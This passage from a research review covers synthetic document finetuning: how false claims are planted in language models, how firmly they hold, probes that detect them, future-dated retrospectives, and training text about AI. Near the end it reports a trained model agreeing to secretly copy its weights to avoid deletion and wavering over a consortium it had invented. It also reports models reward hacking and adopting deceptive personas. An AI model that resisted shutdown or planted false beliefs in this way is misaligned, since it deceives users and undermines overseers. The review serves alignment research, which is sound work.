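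Models trained on subtle and before-cutoff claims consistently used them in practical tasks. The egregious claims had less effect on these tasks, though some still changed the models' answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Although all the synthetic documents were in English, the models gave the false answers about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

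To test how robust the belief was, the team told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. This weakened the belief only slightly. When they asked it what was wrong with a passage containing the false claim, it usually missed the error, except with the least plausible claims. The model trained on the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

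The hardest conversational test was a four-turn debate in which Claude tried to talk the model out of its claim. Models trained on subtle and before-cutoff claims mostly kept to them, and often tried to persuade Claude instead. In one debate, the model maintained that the Kansas abortion amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, when voters had actually rejected it. The model cited high rural turnout and a campaign about "reasonable restrictions", both from the universe context. Claude mostly questioned whether so narrow a win could have had such immediate legal effects, and did not point out that the amendment lost. The debate therefore shows that the model can defend its story against objections to the story's logic, which is easier than defending it against the facts.

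Belief fell substantially under a stronger challenge, a simulated web search that returned a full description of the true version of events. But a search result supporting the false version had a similar effect on the original model, shifting it toward a claim it had never trained on. Authoritative text in the prompt seems to sway the models whether or not it is true. A model trained on the 2041 Mars entries might likewise correct itself after finding current articles that treat the question as open, but only if something prompted it to search.

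Slocum and colleagues found that extra reasoning did not consistently reduce a model's belief in implanted false claims. They implanted six claims, two from each class except after-cutoff, in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model that can reason before answering. They then prompted it to question its own knowledge and varied how long it reasoned, for example by asking for up to 30 steps or fixing the exact number of tokens. The model switched between the true and false versions of a claim partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and for the more plausible claims it usually switched from true to false.

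The team stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model had begun to repeat itself, so the result may not extend to current models, which can reason for much longer. However, there is no sign that more capable models resist SDF better. Across three families of open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models held the false claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. Training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the April 2025 account of SDF before giving it the false documents didn't protect it either, and it adopted the claims just as readily.

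### Dose, diversity and the starting point

Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, models gave the false answer to most direct questions about subtle and before-cutoff claims. More documents further increased belief in egregious claims, as well as scores on a harder test in which the model read full descriptions of the true and false versions and chose the more likely one.

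Repeating documents could partly replace writing new ones. When the team kept the amount of training constant but used fewer distinct documents, the model's belief in the more plausible claims persisted. For one egregious claim, that programmers routinely skip any code below an "ignore" comment, the belief rate on open questions fell from 80% with 40,000 distinct documents to 50% with 2,000 repeated many times.

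The variety of the documents had a different effect from their number. The team kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate it. With the fewest prompts, the corpus contained only paraphrases of the universe context. More varied documents hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but they made it much more likely to use the claim in the indirect tasks. The Mars claim might therefore influence a model's advice on planning a space mission more if it appeared in obituaries, museum captions and textbooks than in 40,000 versions of one encyclopedia entry.

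The best predictor of success was how plausible the model had found the claim beforehand. The original model's plausibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted success only weakly. A better predictor was the log-probability it gave to the false version of a claim in multiple-choice questions that also offered the true version. On most tests, a curve fitted to these log-probabilities accounted for about 60% of the variation in belief among the 24 claims (r² near 0.6).

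Some of this relationship is unsurprising, because the team predicted the final belief rate rather than the increase. A claim the model already favoured would have a high final belief rate even if training had no effect. But probability theory would also predict this pattern for a reader who treated the documents as evidence. Suppose a corpus multiplies the odds of any claim by 1,000. A claim that starts at 50% would rise to 99.9%, while one that starts at 1 in 100,000 would reach only 1%. On this reading, the model is right to take its prior into account but wrong to treat fabricated documents as evidence.

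None of the 24 claims was a contested question in this report's sense. But a model that has learned from both sides of a real dispute should start by giving each side a probability well above zero, and such claims are among the easiest for SDF to implant. Persuading a model that one side of an even dispute turned out to be right would be easier than persuading it that honeybees break the sound barrier. This is worrying for calibration, because SDF may most easily make a model sure about the questions on which it should stay uncertain.

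### Reading a claim compared with training on it

Slocum and colleagues also tested a model that had no extra training and read the false claim in its prompt. To give this approach a fair chance, they had Claude write 20 system prompts, which are instructions placed ahead of the conversation, each as convincing as possible, and they used the most effective one. (They tried a third method as well, which edits the particular weights thought to store a fact, but it did poorly on nearly everything.)

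The prompted model used the false claims in practical tasks and estimates, much as the trained models did. Wang and colleagues had found that a prompt could match or beat SDF for plausible claims on simpler tests. But the prompted model differed from the trained models under scrutiny. When warned that it had been finetuned on something false, it replied that Kansas voters had defeated the amendment. In the debate, it first defended the false result, then apologised and called its account problematic.

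The prompted model's weights had not changed, so it could still draw on what it had learned about the real vote. The suspect claim was also easy to identify because it was in the prompt. A trained model given the same warning doesn't have the claim in its prompt and would have to work out which of its many beliefs was false. A user who pastes in the 2041 entry and asks whether it can be trusted is therefore in a better position than one who asks a model trained on it.

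SDF normally requires a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger wanted to train a single model that would accept any claim they put in its prompt. In their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, each training example starts with a tag containing a claim, followed by a document that assumes the claim is true. They masked the loss on the tag and its contents, and mixed in true claims and ordinary conversations so that the model would otherwise behave normally. To test the model, they gave it a tag containing a claim it had not seen in training, then asked it questions.

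The experiments mainly used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and a bank of about 10,000 false claims on 31 subjects. An answer counted towards the belief rate only if it agreed with the claim and never cited the tag or prompt as the source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about unseen claims, the original model's belief rate was 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and then by about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in claims, reaching 0.86 at 10,000. But the unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rates were lower for false claims from two public datasets.

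The new beliefs were also weaker than those from ordinary SDF. In one test, Sutradhar and Roger asked the model about its claim, then told it that reliable sources disagreed, and finally said they had checked and it should correct itself. They counted a belief as held only if the model asserted the claim all three times. The prompt-conditioned model did so more often than the original model with the same claim in its prompt, but less often than models trained on the individual claims. They then added a training stage that rewarded the model for following a claim without mentioning the tag. This raised its score under push-back, though not to the level of ordinary SDF, and they warn that it may only have taught the model not to mention the tag.

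Whether a false claim stays within its frame may depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At the lowest of the three rates Sutradhar and Roger tried, the false claims affected the model only when they were in the tag, but at twice that rate the model began to assert them without the tag.

DOCTAG failed to confine the claim to the documents, even though it always appeared with them in training, possibly because it gave no information about what followed. To predict a document about 450°F ovens, the model had to store the claim in its weights. With a tag that stated the claim, the model could get it from the prompt instead. If this explanation is right, a retrospective that opened with a summary of its conclusion might do less damage than one that revealed it gradually, at least with gentle training.

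### Does the model only play along?

A model might give the false answer because it has learned that the conversation calls for it, while still treating the true version as true in some other sense. To check this, Slocum and colleagues compared SDF models with the original model, which they gave the universe context in its prompt and told to pretend that the false claim was true. The prompted model gave the false answer to most direct questions, as an SDF model does, but often dropped the claim when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

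They then tested the models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, which should lead a model trained to avoid harm to stop pretending. For subtle and before-cutoff claims, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did. The effect of SDF is therefore harder to override than that of an instruction to pretend. The comparison can't rule out that the SDF model is also pretending, in a way that no situation interrupts, but users would then get the same wrong answers as they would from a model that believed the claim. Training on material that openly asks for pretence has a different result, which is covered with the evidence on labelled documents.

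Slocum and colleagues also checked the model's activations. They trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, such as whether a named organisation was a company or a plant, then applied it to the true and false versions of each implanted claim. For all but the most egregious claims, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

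This result is weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because the prompted model's claims also registered as true even though it abandoned many of them under pressure. A standard probe may be detecting which version of the facts the model is currently using, and that version could be one it would soon give up.

The team therefore built a more demanding test, an adversarial probe, to look for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. They trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on synthetic documents asserting 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and collected statements on 20 other subjects they had not implanted. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. Without the true claims in synthetic documents, the probe could have succeeded just by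 recognising which subjects those documents covered.

Slocum and colleagues found that these probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, missing only three of the five before-cutoff claims and all the after-cutoff ones. So for every egregious and subtle claim, the model's activations still differed from those for genuine knowledge, even where its answers consistently favoured the claim.

That difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the claim. When the team broke one such probe into more interpretable parts, some parts responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as a falsehood detector should. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may partly have detected their style. A fabricated retrospective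 that presents its claim as old news would use fewer such words, so it might be harder to detect with a probe.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for disbelief more directly. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they would tend to produce, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false claim from its prompt. When the prompt-conditioned model processed a false claim in the tag, they appeared about as rarely as they did for a true one. The same model abandoned false claims more readily than ordinary SDF models when challenged, so the absence of these words doesn't guarantee a firm belief.

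### Why a belief rate is not a credence

Most of the results above are belief rates, not credences. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' work, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies that can conflict, rather than crisp beliefs that a researcher can look up.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that human reviewers always skip code below an "ignore" comment, and instructed it to hide security flaws in the code it wrote for users. The model sometimes added "ignore" comments to its code, as if relying on the claim. But when they showed it the true and false versions of the claim and asked which was more likely, it almost never chose the false one.

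The way researchers score answers creates another problem. On open questions, Slocum and colleagues discarded any answer their judge found ambiguous. This is reasonable when the truth is known, but on a contested question the ambiguous answer is often the best one. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about whether there was ever life on Mars. It says there was in 30 answers, denies it in 10, and calls the matter unresolved in 60. Discarding the 60 gives a belief rate of 30 out of 40, or 75%, even though the model usually gave a suitably uncertain answer.

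Sutradhar and Roger used a stricter definition of belief, counting an answer only if it followed the claim without citing the prompt. In a small side experiment, the original model followed the claim in its prompt in 30% of its answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. After training on 500 documents for each of 40 claims, these figures rose to 57% and 32%. Measured on the same answers, belief roughly doubled under the looser definition and quadrupled under the stricter one.

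Even with the scoring fixed, the 0.86 for the largest set of training claims could mean several things. For example, the model might accept 86% of the claims completely and reject the rest, or it might waver on all of them and follow each one in 86% of its answers. In either case, it could sound certain every time and never tell a user that a claim was 86% likely. Calculating a Brier score requires the probability the model gives to each claim, and those probabilities could differ greatly between the two cases.

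Slocum and colleagues recorded the log-probability of each false answer before training. They used these values to predict how well SDF would work, but reported the outcome as belief rates. Recording the log-probabilities again after training would show how far the model's credence had moved, including any shift too small to change its preferred answer.

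## Documents dated after the model's training data ends

A model that learns a false result for the Kansas abortion vote has also been trained on news reports of the real result, but its training data contains no reports from 2036. A fabricated retrospective with a future date could therefore make a claim that nothing else in the data contradicts. But the date might also keep the claim from changing the model's answers about the present, if the model learns the entry as a statement about 2041.

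The outcome depends partly on whether the model learns the claim as a prediction or as a report. A model that learns "Three laboratories will find fossil microbes in 2036" could still answer that nobody has found any yet, but one that learns "Three laboratories found fossil microbes" will treat the question as settled.

### Events just after the cutoff

Slocum and colleagues implanted claims that report events after the model's training data ends. The five claims they list as tested concern news from December 2024 to June 2025, about a year or more after that cutoff. One is that the Syrian government swiftly crushed the uprising of December 2024, which in reality overthrew Bashar al-Assad. They illustrate this type of claim with another example, that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS (a group of large emerging economies) in January 2025, but do not list it among the claims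 tested.

The original model already gave the false version of these events at a high rate. Slocum and colleagues explain that they started from surprising real events and wrote false versions in which those events didn't happen. Anyone whose news stopped in 2023 would probably have expected Assad to stay in power. A high belief rate after training is therefore weak evidence that the training changed anything. A fabricated retrospective tends to report a dramatic event instead of denying one, so the model would usually find its claim less likely before training.

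The change was clearer in how often the models answered. When asked open questions about these events, the original model declined half the time, saying that the event came after its knowledge cutoff, while the trained model did so only 20% of the time. The published belief rates don't show this difference because they exclude refusals and ambiguous answers. If both models gave the false version in 90% of their answers, their belief rates would be identical, but over 100 questions the original model would state the falsehood 45 times and the trained model 72 times.

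When the date fell after its training data ended, the original model answered "I can't know that" about half the time. That is the best answer available to it, and training on the documents removed more than half of those answers.

The adversarial probes missed all the after-cutoff claims. Slocum and colleagues also report results from an easier version of the test, without the implanted true claims. In that version, the probes caught more of the before-cutoff claims but still classified every after-cutoff claim as genuine knowledge. This fits the idea that the model had learned nothing that contradicted the after-cutoff claims. It doesn't prove that the model strongly believed them, because a claim that seemed likely before training may already have looked true to a probe.

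### Simulated events of the 2030s

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) sets its invented events further ahead, between 2030 and 2035, to provide a fair test of methods for updating a model's knowledge. Real changes, such as a new prime minister, soon appear in the training data of newer models. Invented changes to existing facts, such as moving the United Kingdom to Oceania, contradict much else that a model has learned. In one older benchmark of such changes, 38% of the facts link two things that appear together in at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.39% in the new benchmark, ParallelEvents. The team wanted this lack of contradicting text, which is a danger with fabricated retrospectives.

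To build the benchmark, the researchers took structured records of past events from Wikidata, a public database, and prompted language models to write records in the same format for new events. The new records had to fit what is already known about the future, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament. Two annotators then checked that the details were consistent within each event (a typhoon's severity has to match its wind speed) and between events (two disasters can't strike the same place at the same time). The team discarded and regenerated about 27% of the events. In the remaining events, they edited 35% of the people, places and other entities by hand. The work took about 350 hours and produced 41 events, including a British general election, a global economic crisis, and a 2034 football World Cup with 47,748 new facts.

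Their update method, Synapse, has two phases. In the first, the model learns to predict news articles of about 1,000 words, which GPT-4.1 wrote from the facts. Each event has 6 to 15 articles, in styles that include live updates and retrospective analyses, so part of this corpus is fabricated retrospectives. In the second phase, the model trains on pairs of answers to questions about the events. It learns to prefer an answer that reaches the new fact through reasoning over one that is outdated, made up or a refusal. Other pairs train it to decline questions about events or details that the new facts don't cover.

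The main comparison used 542 facts about 29 events. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, as the share of questions answered correctly:

| Method | All questions | Single facts | Chains of facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing selected weights (MEMIT) | 9% | 11% | 5% | 13% |
| Putting 32 relevant facts in the prompt (IKE) | 64% | 96% | 44% | 41% |
| Synapse | 74% | 88% | 44% | 84% |
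| Synapse with ten facts in the prompt | 80% | 99% | 55% | 77% |

Ordinary finetuning on the questions and preferred answers, using LoRA or training a single layer, averaged only 12%. Methods that searched a graph of the new facts and added what they found to the prompt averaged 17% and left 73% of questions unanswered, partly because the search often missed the relevant fact.

Synapse's largest advantage was on questions about an event's consequences, such as its effect on an economy, which the facts alone don't answer. Models with the facts in their prompts declined to answer 44% of these questions. Some of Synapse's advantage therefore comes from answering more often, which the second phase rewarded. But Synapse also had to reason from the premise that the event had happened, and it could do this after reading only a handful of articles about each event. The earlier experiments typically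 used 40,000 synthetic documents per claim.

Synapse still worked fairly well as the number of facts grew. Llama's accuracy was 86% with 150 facts, 74% with 542 and 73% with 1,536. Most of its errors relative to prompting were on exact numbers, such as the wind speed of a typhoon. A corpus of retrospectives might likewise teach a model that someone had found microbes on Mars without teaching it how many laboratories were involved.

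These scores measure something different from calibration, and in one respect the opposite. If a user in 2026 asks who won the 2034 World Cup, the best answer is that it hasn't happened yet. The benchmark counts this answer as wrong, and Synapse trains the model not to give it. A correct answer on the benchmark is also ambiguous, because the model might believe the tournament is over or might have learned only what will be true in 2034. Zheng and colleagues marked answers right or wrong without recording how sure the model was, so their results can't separate these two cases.

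The researchers used 258 unanswerable questions to check whether the models began claiming to know things that the articles had left out. Some questions were about other events in the 2030s, and others were about tiny details of the invented ones. Llama declined 81% of them before training and 83% after Synapse training combined with general assistant data. Without the general data, the figure fell to 69%. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, dropped from 77% to 66% even with the general data. A detailed account of 2034 therefore needn't make a model confident about the rest of the decade, at least when many training examples teach it to decline. In this experiment, 40% of the event-specific pairs did so, but a corpus of retrospectives would normally contain no such examples.

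It isn't clear that the future dates made the facts easier to insert. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues used Synapse to insert 100 changes to existing facts, like the move to Oceania. The model correctly answered 77% of unseen questions about the effects of these changes, close to its score on future events. The two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the method evidently worked despite the model's existing knowledge.

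### Guessing the month of an invented headline

In *Time-R1*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) used invented news to train a model to predict when events would happen. They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, and first trained it to infer the dates and order of events from *New York Times* headlines and summaries published between 2016 and 2023. They then trained it on 7,000 real articles from January to July 2024 and about half as many invented ones set between August 2024 and February 2025. They tested the model on real articles from August 2024 to February 2025, so they kept real articles from that period out of the training set.

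DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, wrote the invented articles. Each prompt contained three real headlines and summaries from one section of the newspaper, all from May to July 2024, and an instruction to write six new ones set in a particular later month. The model was therefore extrapolating from recent news, with no information from the months it was writing about.

In both practice and testing, the model read a headline and summary, wrote out its reasoning and named a month. The accuracy score fell with the size of the error:

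score = e^(−0.1 × months of error)

An exact answer scored 1, an answer one month off scored 0.90, and an answer six months off scored 0.55. Answers could also gain up to 0.1 for correct formatting and lose points for rambling. The finished model averaged 0.778 on the test, compared with 0.604 for the untrained Qwen model it started from and 0.750 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model more than 200 times as large.

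The scale makes these results look better than they are. If the test articles were spread evenly over the seven months, a program that always answered "July 2024" in the correct format would score about 0.78, the same as the finished model. One that always answered "November 2024" would score about 0.95. Liu and colleagues also chose which saved version of the model to report by its score on the test articles, which favours their own model in the comparison.

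The effect of the invented articles is unknown because neither of the team's two ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of the training to see its effect, removed them. Skipping the first stage lowered the score to 0.733, and using a simpler reward made the model worse at the first-stage tasks. The invented articles may have taught the model something about how news develops, or only that dates after July 2024 were acceptable answers.

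The experiment has little bearing on belief either. The model read the invented articles in its prompts and earned rewards for the month it named, but it was never trained to predict their text, as it would be in pretraining. Every question was about when an event would happen, with the event itself assumed, so the experiment didn't test whether the model believed that the event would happen or already had. The reward also didn't encourage calibration, because the model had to name a single month instead of spreading probability over several, and it lost 0.2 or 0.3 points for an answer such as "none" or "no event".

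### Which year the model takes it to be

A model can treat 2036 as the future only if it has some notion of the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this notion in two ways, the first of which uses grammar. They gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The model's implied current year is the earliest year for which the present and future forms are more probable. For 13 models that had only been pretrained, the implied year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

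The second way is to ask the model for the year. Before post-training, the answers varied with the wording of the question. After the first step of post-training, the OLMo 2 models examined consistently said 2023, which was the most common year in the data for that step.

The year a model states can differ from the year its grammar implies. The team trained a small OLMo 2 model to expect the current year in its system prompt, then tested it with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the year it had been given 94.6% of the time, but its grammar matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030, however extreme the date in the prompt. Qwen3.5-27B did best among the other models they tried, and its grammar matched the prompt for 53% of the years. Editing the weights could change either the stated year or the implied year, but neither edit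 changed both.

Some developers put the current date in the system prompt. This should help a model say that it is 2026, but a model trained on retrospectives could still describe the events of the 2030s in the past tense.

Another of the team's experiments shows that future-dated text can change which year a model treats as the present. They added a fixed number to every year in the data for the first step of post-training and trained a new model on the result. When the new dates centred on 2041, the model's stated year was 2041 and its implied year rose to 2040, although its choice of tense across all years fitted the new date poorly. Larger shifts worked less well. With a target of 2223, the implied year stayed at 2022. Shifting the dates backwards also mostly failed, and the implied year stayed at 2020 for targets from 1988 to 2017.

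Those models learned from a whole dataset with shifted dates, so a few retrospectives among ordinary text would have less influence. But the implied year seems to come from how often different verbs follow each year in the training text. van Adrichem and colleagues counted the verbs that followed phrases like "In 2019 there" in OLMo 2's pretraining text and found that the model's probabilities for those verbs were close to their frequencies in the text. When pretraining switched to a second set of text, the implied year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Ordinary text rarely mentions 2036, so a modest number of retrospectives could supply most of the sentences about that year, nearly all in the past tense.

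The way the model chooses a tense adds to this concern. In the larger OLMo 2 model, the team found a single direction in the activations, at the last token of the year, that controls the choice. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from another year, the model's verb changed to match that year. They compare this to recalling a fact, where the tense is an attribute of the year. If that is right, the model has learned to associate 2036 with "will" rather than to compare 2036 with the current date, and training on different text could change that association.

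### Whether a claim keeps its date

Knowing the current year protects a model only if it has also stored the date of the claim. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, showed that training can tie facts to dates. They trained a model on news texts with the year of publication in front of each one. They then put a year in front of each question and asked the model about facts that change, such as which team a basketball player is on. The model remembered facts from the training period better than one trained without the dates. It was also better calibrated about the years after its training text ended, with a wider gap in confidence between facts that had changed in the past and facts that had stayed the same.

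The questions asked what was true in a given year, so this is the best evidence for the protective view. A model that had learned from dates in this way might associate the Mars entry with 2041 and keep its answer for 2026 unchanged. But the dates in that training were true and appeared in the same place in every text, whereas a fabricated retrospective has a false date that may be mentioned only in passing. Users also rarely include a year in their questions, so the model would have to supply one itself.

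A user could ask the model to answer as of 2026. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told models to answer as though their knowledge ended on an earlier date. This worked reasonably well for questions directly about later events, but often failed when a later event mattered to the answer and the question didn't mention it. A model trained on the Mars entries might therefore answer that no one had found microbes as of 2026, yet still advise a space agency to send its next rover to an ancient river delta because the entries describe fossils there.

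For some contested questions, even a perfect date label would not be enough. The winner of an election in 2040 has no bearing on who holds the office today. But if laboratories find fossil microbes in 2036, then Mars once had life, and that is already true in 2026. A model that accepts the entry purely as a prediction should still become more confident about life on Mars:

P(life) = P(discovery) + P(life | no discovery) × (1 − P(discovery))

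Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that someone correctly discovers past microbial life on Mars by 2036, and a 45% chance that such life existed if nobody discovers it by then. Its overall probability of past life is 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.90, or about 50%. If the retrospectives raise its probability of a discovery to 60%, its probability of past life rises to 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40, or 78%. Its answers could still give the correct date and correctly state that nobody has found microbes on Mars. But its probability that they once lived there would be 28 points higher, without any new evidence from Mars.

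## Documents that settle questions about AI itself

Unlike whether Mars once had life, the answer to a contested question about AI can depend on what people write, because a model trained on that writing is one of the systems the question is about. Training a model on a report that AI systems turned out to be trustworthy might make the model more trustworthy, and the report would then be partly true because someone wrote it. The experiment that comes closest to testing a fabricated retrospective is also about AI.

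### A verdict from 2027

In 2026, a researcher trained Qwen3-32B on documents from an imagined 2027 in which scientists had found that advanced language models are moral persons, meaning that their interests matter in their own right. The universe context described the Machine Cognition Consortium, an invented group of philosophers, cognitive scientists and specialists in the inner workings of models. It assessed fourteen "long-horizon" systems, which keep their memories and run for long periods, against nine core requirements, and eleven met all nine. In one invented test, the systems predicted their own abilities and failures better than about 91% of people could. The consortium concluded without hedging that these systems are moral persons and that whoever deploys them has to take their interests into account.

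The researcher used the method of Slocum and colleagues to generate 6,903 documents of about 1,000 tokens each, including industry articles, patent claims and documents from presidential commissions. The model trained on the set three times, for a total of about 23 million tokens.

Like the 2041 Mars entry, these documents are written from a later date and present a currently open question as settled. Fossil microbes would end the dispute about Mars, but a consortium's report could not end the dispute about AI, which is partly philosophical. A reader could be certain that the report will appear in 2027 and still think its conclusion is wrong.

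The usual measures of belief depth compare an implanted claim with the true version, which nobody knows in this case. The researcher therefore wrote a rival version of 2027 in which the same consortium decided that the systems are not moral persons, which is closer to the prevailing opinion in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged which of the two worlds each answer fitted. The original model's answers mostly fitted the rival world, though some measures were split almost evenly. The trained model scored highly for the implanted world, and so did the original model when it had the universe context in its prompt. The claim was about as easy to implant as the subtle and after-cutoff claims that Slocum and colleagues tested, although the researcher had expected a controversial claim from a made-up institution to be harder.

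These scores don't measure the model's credence in AI personhood. Both worlds contain the consortium, so a model that assigned the consortium's existence a very low probability would still have had to favour one verdict or the other. The scoring also discarded ambiguous answers such as "philosophers disagree". The researcher never measured the probability the model gave to the contested claim, before or after training.

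### Where the verdict changed behaviour

The researcher then looked for effects on the model's moral judgements. In one scenario, set in 2028, a language model had taken money from its user's bitcoin wallet and defended this as payment for degrading work. The researcher asked 50 questions about the scenario, such as who was responsible, using five variants of each of ten questions. The original model almost never sided with the AI. The trained model sided with it in 38% of its answers, and the original model did so far more often than that when its prompt included the universe context.

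The researcher suspects that the trained model needed a reminder. Most of the questions mentioned neither the date nor the phrase "long-horizon", whereas the prompted model had the whole verdict in its prompt. An informal conversation supports this. A user asked whether it was all right to delete an annoying language model, and the trained model said that it generally was. When the user added that the language model was a long-horizon agent, the trained model's written reasoning mentioned the consortium and the possibility that deletion could be like ending a person's life.

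The claim thus stayed partly tied to the date and vocabulary of its documents, which gives some reason to hope that a retrospective's claim will stay confined to its own period. The protection was incomplete, since the bitcoin answers still shifted. It also depends on the subject, because people can hardly ask about life on Mars without using words that a Mars retrospective would use.

The researcher also ran a broader test with Petri, a tool in which one model holds a long conversation with the model under test and another model scores the result. The test covered seven scenarios with five conversations each, but some of the original model's runs failed, often leaving four for comparison. The trained and original models behaved much alike in five scenarios, including one where the model could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down and one where it chose between a human and an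 AI who both needed a scarce resource. In a sixth, about leaked evidence that other AI systems were being mistreated, the trained model scored worse mainly because it invented tool calls, which has little to do with personhood.

Training changed the model's answers most in an interview about AI welfare. The fictional verdict covered eleven systems from 2027, not including Qwen3-32B, but the trained model called itself a moral person and claimed to have goals that nobody had given it. In one conversation, it agreed that it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion. However, it called disabling a shutdown mechanism illegitimate.

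When the auditor challenged the model about the consortium, which doesn't exist, the model repeatedly switched between admitting it had made the consortium up and citing it again. This exchange accounts for some of the model's poor score in this scenario, because the judge marked it down for fabrication. The model asserted or withdrew the claim depending on the state of the argument, so its wavering shouldn't be read as a moderate credence.

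The experiment tested one claim on one model in a few dozen conversations, so its results are hard to generalise. The training mix also had no ordinary web text, which may have led the model to cite the consortium more than it otherwise would have. The choice of model, however, may have weakened the effect. *Consciousness Cluster* reports that models trained to say they were conscious acquired preferences absent from the training text. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), these included sadness about shutdown and a desire for autonomy, and the effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B, a close relative of the model in the personhood experiment.

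### Claims that training can make true

A model that applies a document's conclusions about AI to itself may start to resemble the systems described. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tested this with documents stating that a certain claim is false but that Qwen3 believes it. After training, the model acted as if it believed the claim only when its system prompt identified it as Qwen3. Hu, Wright and colleagues found a similar effect on behavior in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Documents that merely discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, which means earning a reward by a trick instead of doing the task, could raise or lower how often the model reward hacked.

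Training documents about AI can also affect a model unintentionally. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, describes an early version that sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI. This probably happened because its training data included published transcripts from the company's research on deceptive models.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this effect in pretraining. They call the harmful version self-fulfilling misalignment, in which training on text about AI systems that defy their developers' intentions leads models to do the same. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, and varied only the text about AI.

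To measure the effect, the team wrote 4,174 questions in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misaligned option always offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or survival. For each of 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, the team generated roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well, and about as many in which it chose badly. They took the other 1,503 questions from textbook material and wrote no documents for them. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text and included research papers, news reports and film summaries.

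The table gives the share of questions on which each model picked the misaligned action before any post-training:

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Misaligned documents added only at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% |
| Aligned documents added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
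| Aligned documents added only at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% |

When synthetic documents were spread over all of training, those about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect than those about badly behaved AI, which made no real difference on the textbook questions. Models trained on the documents only at the end shifted further in both directions, even though they were trained on only about 500 million synthetic tokens, a tenth as many as the others. A developer would probably get more effect per document by putting retrospectives into the final stretch of pretraining than by scattering them through the web text.

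The article questions partly test what the model was taught directly, since each had thousands of documents written around it. The textbook questions are a fairer test, and aligned documents also cut misaligned choices on those from about 40% to 6%. However, all the questions had the model choose between two options, with no chance to act, and the team trained only one model of each kind.

The questions also can't distinguish what a model believes about AI from how it behaves. When a pretrained model receives a prompt that begins "You are an AI" and offers two options, it predicts which one an AI would choose, so the same output is both its expectation about AI systems and its own choice. If a fabricated retrospective is about Mars, a researcher can check the model's answer against facts about the planet, but here the documents describe AI behavior, and the model's answer is an example of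 that behavior.

Stories had much less effect than the targeted documents when Tice and colleagues added them to the later part of training. One set came from a project that Aaron describes in *Silicon Morality Plays*. The project produced 5,000 AI-written novels by adding kind AI characters to familiar plots, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion. Tice and colleagues suggest that most of a novel's text is plot and scenery, and that low-stakes kindness may be too far from the high-stakes choices in the test. An encyclopedia entry dated 2041 on how AI turned out would be closer to the dense, factual documents that worked.

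### How well the effect survives later training

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, first on about 4 billion tokens of conversations and then on preferred answers. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model given aligned documents throughout. The model given misaligned documents throughout also did better than the ordinary one, at 21%. The team tentatively suggests that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that already represents it clearly. This benefit isn't dependable, though, because adding misaligned documents only at the end left the rate at about 42% even after post-training.

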